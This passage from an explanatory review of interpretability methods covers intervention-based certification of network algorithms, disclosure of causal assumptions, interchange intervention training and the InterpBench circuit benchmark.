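| Trained to follow one of the four rules for each digit, chosen at random | 20 | 99.0% | 33% |
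| Built to bypass the pointer's unit | 10 | 100% | 52% |

The 52% figure therefore applies only to the networks that used colour, not to all 50. Those networks were also the most accurate on ordinary images, where colour always predicts the correct answer.

More ordinary images would not have revealed the fault. Suppose two candidates fit every observation but disagree about 72% of the edits. On each of those edits, any algorithm the auditor reports can match at most one candidate, so it must be wrong about at least 36% of all edits for one of the two. Khanzadeh and colleagues calculate a limit of about this size for their task.

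Their method for certifying an explanation runs edits until the remaining candidates agree:

1. List all candidates that fit the log of ordinary images.
2. Find the smallest edit on which at least two of them disagree.
3. Run it on the network and discard every candidate that predicted the wrong answer.
4. Repeat until the remaining candidates agree about every edit up to a chosen size.

If the right algorithm was on the list, it is still there at the end. Every remaining algorithm agrees with it on all edits up to that size, so any of them correctly predicts the network's answers under those edits. This guarantee holds for every such edit, whereas Asiaee's certificates bound an average with a stated probability.

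When each edit could change up to two properties, the method never needed more than six of the 21 possible edits. Separating 64 candidates takes at least six yes-or-no answers in the worst case. An auditor who tried random edits until the remaining candidates agreed had to change three times as many properties. In a second study, where the ink varied continuously between green and red and the auditor allowed an error of 0.05 in the network's output probability, the method needed an average of 13.6 edits per image.

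Khanzadeh and colleagues checked every certificate by running all the edits it covered. They found no errors across 53,496 runs in which the right algorithm was on the list. That condition is important, as the ten bypass networks show. In these networks, the answer depends on a second route that uses colour, not on the pointer unit. A probe of the pointer unit would still support the intended algorithm, because the unit responds to shape and correctly indicates the size of 99% of mismatched digits.

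With edits to the image alone, the method concluded that the pointer's unit depends on colour. This correctly predicted every answer within the limit, although it is false of the unit. Changing the unit directly would expose the mistake, because all 64 candidates predict that the network will then select the other digit, but the change has no effect. When Khanzadeh and colleagues allowed the method to change up to two properties or units, it still issued a certificate every time, and every certificate was wrong. This happened because the method runs only interventions for which the candidates predict different results, and they all made the same prediction about the pointer's unit. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, refuted 93% of these certificates.

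The audit was also easier than it would be for a language model, because the researchers knew which unit belonged to each digit and could list every candidate. If the variables were spread over many neurons, they would first have to find an alignment, which might be wrong.

### Which assumptions researchers disclose

The false certificates came from assuming that the right algorithm was on the list. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers rarely state the assumptions behind their causal claims. Their slogan, "Validation is not identification", means that a high score shows what happened under intervention but supports a claim about the mechanism only if further conditions hold. They name two such conditions for DAS. The correspondence between network and algorithm must survive interventions, and gradient descent must have found a real alignment instead of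 an artefact.

One coder read ten well-known papers for the audit, including the one that introduced DAS and the one that applied it to Alpaca. None had a section on its identifying assumptions, but six discussed some of them, including both DAS papers. Eight treated a score as support for a causal claim without clearly separating the two questions. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again found no such section. Between 19 and 26 of these papers relied on a score in the same way, depending on how the coders' disagreements were settled.

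The second audit is weak evidence. The coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they couldn't tell whether a paper had a section on assumptions. They also agreed on how much each paper disclosed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Lin and Liu acknowledge that they chose the ten papers deliberately and that the counts do not measure how common the problem is.

Their proposal doesn't depend on the counts. A paper should:

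- say in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim;
- name the strategy that supports the claim;
- list the assumptions in a numbered section;
- for each core assumption, test it, measure how much the result depends on it, or say what finding would count against it;
- explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

In the digit audit, the list of assumptions would have included "the pointer's unit affects the answer", and one swap would have tested that one. Lin and Liu concede that such sections could become a formality. The bypass networks suggest another limit, since researchers can only list assumptions they have noticed.

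### Training a network to follow an algorithm

Another way to avoid having several candidates is to decide in advance which algorithm the network will follow. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, by Geiger and colleagues, introduces *interchange intervention training* (IIT) for this purpose. The researcher first chooses which neurons will hold each variable. Training then minimises

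L(θ) = Σ Loss(IntInv(C, b, s, V), IntInv(N_θ, b, s, Π(V))).

C is the algorithm, N_θ is the network with weights θ, and Π(V) is the group of neurons assigned to the variable V. IntInv is the output after an interchange intervention with base b and source s, and the sum is over pairs of inputs. IIT adjusts the weights and keeps the alignment fixed, while DAS adjusts the alignment and keeps the weights fixed. In IIT, the layers before the swap learn from both runs, and the later layers learn to use the value they receive after it.

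Geiger and colleagues illustrate the method with a network that should say yes only if both of its inputs are 1. It starts with

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.50x₂

and says yes if h₁ + h₂ is greater than 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs. The algorithm treats h₁ as a copy of x₁ and h₂ as a copy of x₂. If we copy h₁ from (1, 0) into (0, 1), the algorithm says yes, but the network has h₁ + h₂ = 0.95 and says no. Over both variables, 26 of the 32 possible swaps succeed, for an IIA of 81%. Swaps that did nothing would score 75%. A single training step on this state raised the IIA to 100% without changing any ordinary answer.

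They tested IIT on three larger tasks. In the first, an image contains four handwritten digits, and the one at the top left determines which of the other three the network must report. In the second, a network turns a written command into a series of moves on a grid. The third uses the sentences with several quantifiers on which BERT had matched the algorithm only partly.

Geiger and colleagues compared IIT with two other ways of using the same algorithm. Multi-task training teaches the network to store the algorithm's variables where a probe can read them, and data augmentation uses the algorithm to label additional inputs. They report that IIT gave the best results on all three tasks, both on test inputs that differed systematically from the training data and in how closely the networks followed the algorithm. The closer match to the algorithm is less surprising, because IIT trains networks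 on the same swaps that are used to measure it. The better results on the test inputs suggest that teaching a network to use a variable can improve generalization more than only teaching it to store the variable.

Geiger and colleagues prove that if the loss is exactly zero for every pair of inputs, the algorithm, reduced to one intermediate variable, is an abstraction of the network. In practice, the loss rarely reaches zero, and researchers use only a sample of the pairs. The abstraction may still hold, as it does in the small example, but researchers then have to test for it separately.

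A loss of zero doesn't show that the algorithm matches the network on every input, because the sum covers only the chosen inputs. If it tests one variable at a time, it also misses failures like that of the invented adding network, which passed every single-source swap. A loss of zero also doesn't show that the algorithm is the only correct description. The invented XOR network would have a loss of zero for either of its two algorithms.

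### Using known circuits to check discovery methods

The guarantee also says little about neurons that belong to no variable. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, point out that IIT never intervenes on them. They give the example of a network that should compute 3x + 2 and has three nodes, only one of them assigned to the algorithm. Suppose training produces

a = 3x, b = x, c = −x, output = a + b + c + 2,

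with a assigned to the variable 3x. Copying a from a run with x = 4 into a run with x = 1 gives 14, as the algorithm predicts. But copying b instead changes the output from 5 to 8, although the algorithm has no place for b. A method that reported b as part of the circuit would be right about the network and wrong by the supposed answer key.

Gupta and colleagues therefore add a second loss:

Σ Loss(y_b, IntInv(N_θ, b, s, U)),

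where U is a part of the network that belongs to no variable and y_b is the correct answer for the base. This penalises the network whenever swapping U changes the answer. With this addition, parts outside the intended circuit had little effect in the trained networks, while some had large effects in networks trained with IIT alone.

InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained in this way. For 85 of them, the circuits come from Tracr, a tool that translates short programs directly into the weights of a transformer. Networks made by Tracr have known circuits, but most of their weights are zero, which makes them a poor model of trained networks. The remaining transformer follows a simplified version of the circuit that researchers proposed for the sentences about Mary and John.

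Gupta and colleagues used networks with known circuits to measure how well five discovery methods recovered those circuits. ACDC, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat a method that learns which components to switch off. An earlier comparison had left this much less certain. A method that estimates each connection's effect from gradients did poorly, but a refined version was competitive with ACDC.

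Good results on such networks may not carry over to a language model. Each InterpBench transformer performs only one task, and Gupta and colleagues note that these networks have too few features to show many concepts sharing the same neurons. InterpBench also assigns every variable to whole attention heads, feed-forward networks or layers. Finding the right component is easier than finding a subspace, which is what DAS has to do.

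The training also removes some obstacles to interpreting interventions. The second loss penalizes the network when an unassigned part changes the answer, whereas ordinary language models contain backup components and layers that correct each other. Because IIT trains on swaps, the network also learns to respond sensibly to hidden states that no input produces. In an ordinary network without this training, the same swap may activate a dormant pathway.

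Gupta and colleagues checked how realistic their networks are. For 11 tasks, they used ACDC to choose components to ablate, then compared the resulting accuracy in transformers trained with their method, transformers made by Tracr, and ordinarily trained transformers. Their transformers behaved more like the ordinary ones than Tracr's did. This supports using their networks to compare methods like ACDC, but the ordinary transformers also learned only one small task each.

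The rules a network was trained to follow can also differ slightly from what it computes. In the digit audit, 20 networks had been trained to follow a chosen rule for each digit, and the certified algorithm matched the chosen rules on 98% of images. On the other images, the certificates were still correct, because the networks had departed from the rules.
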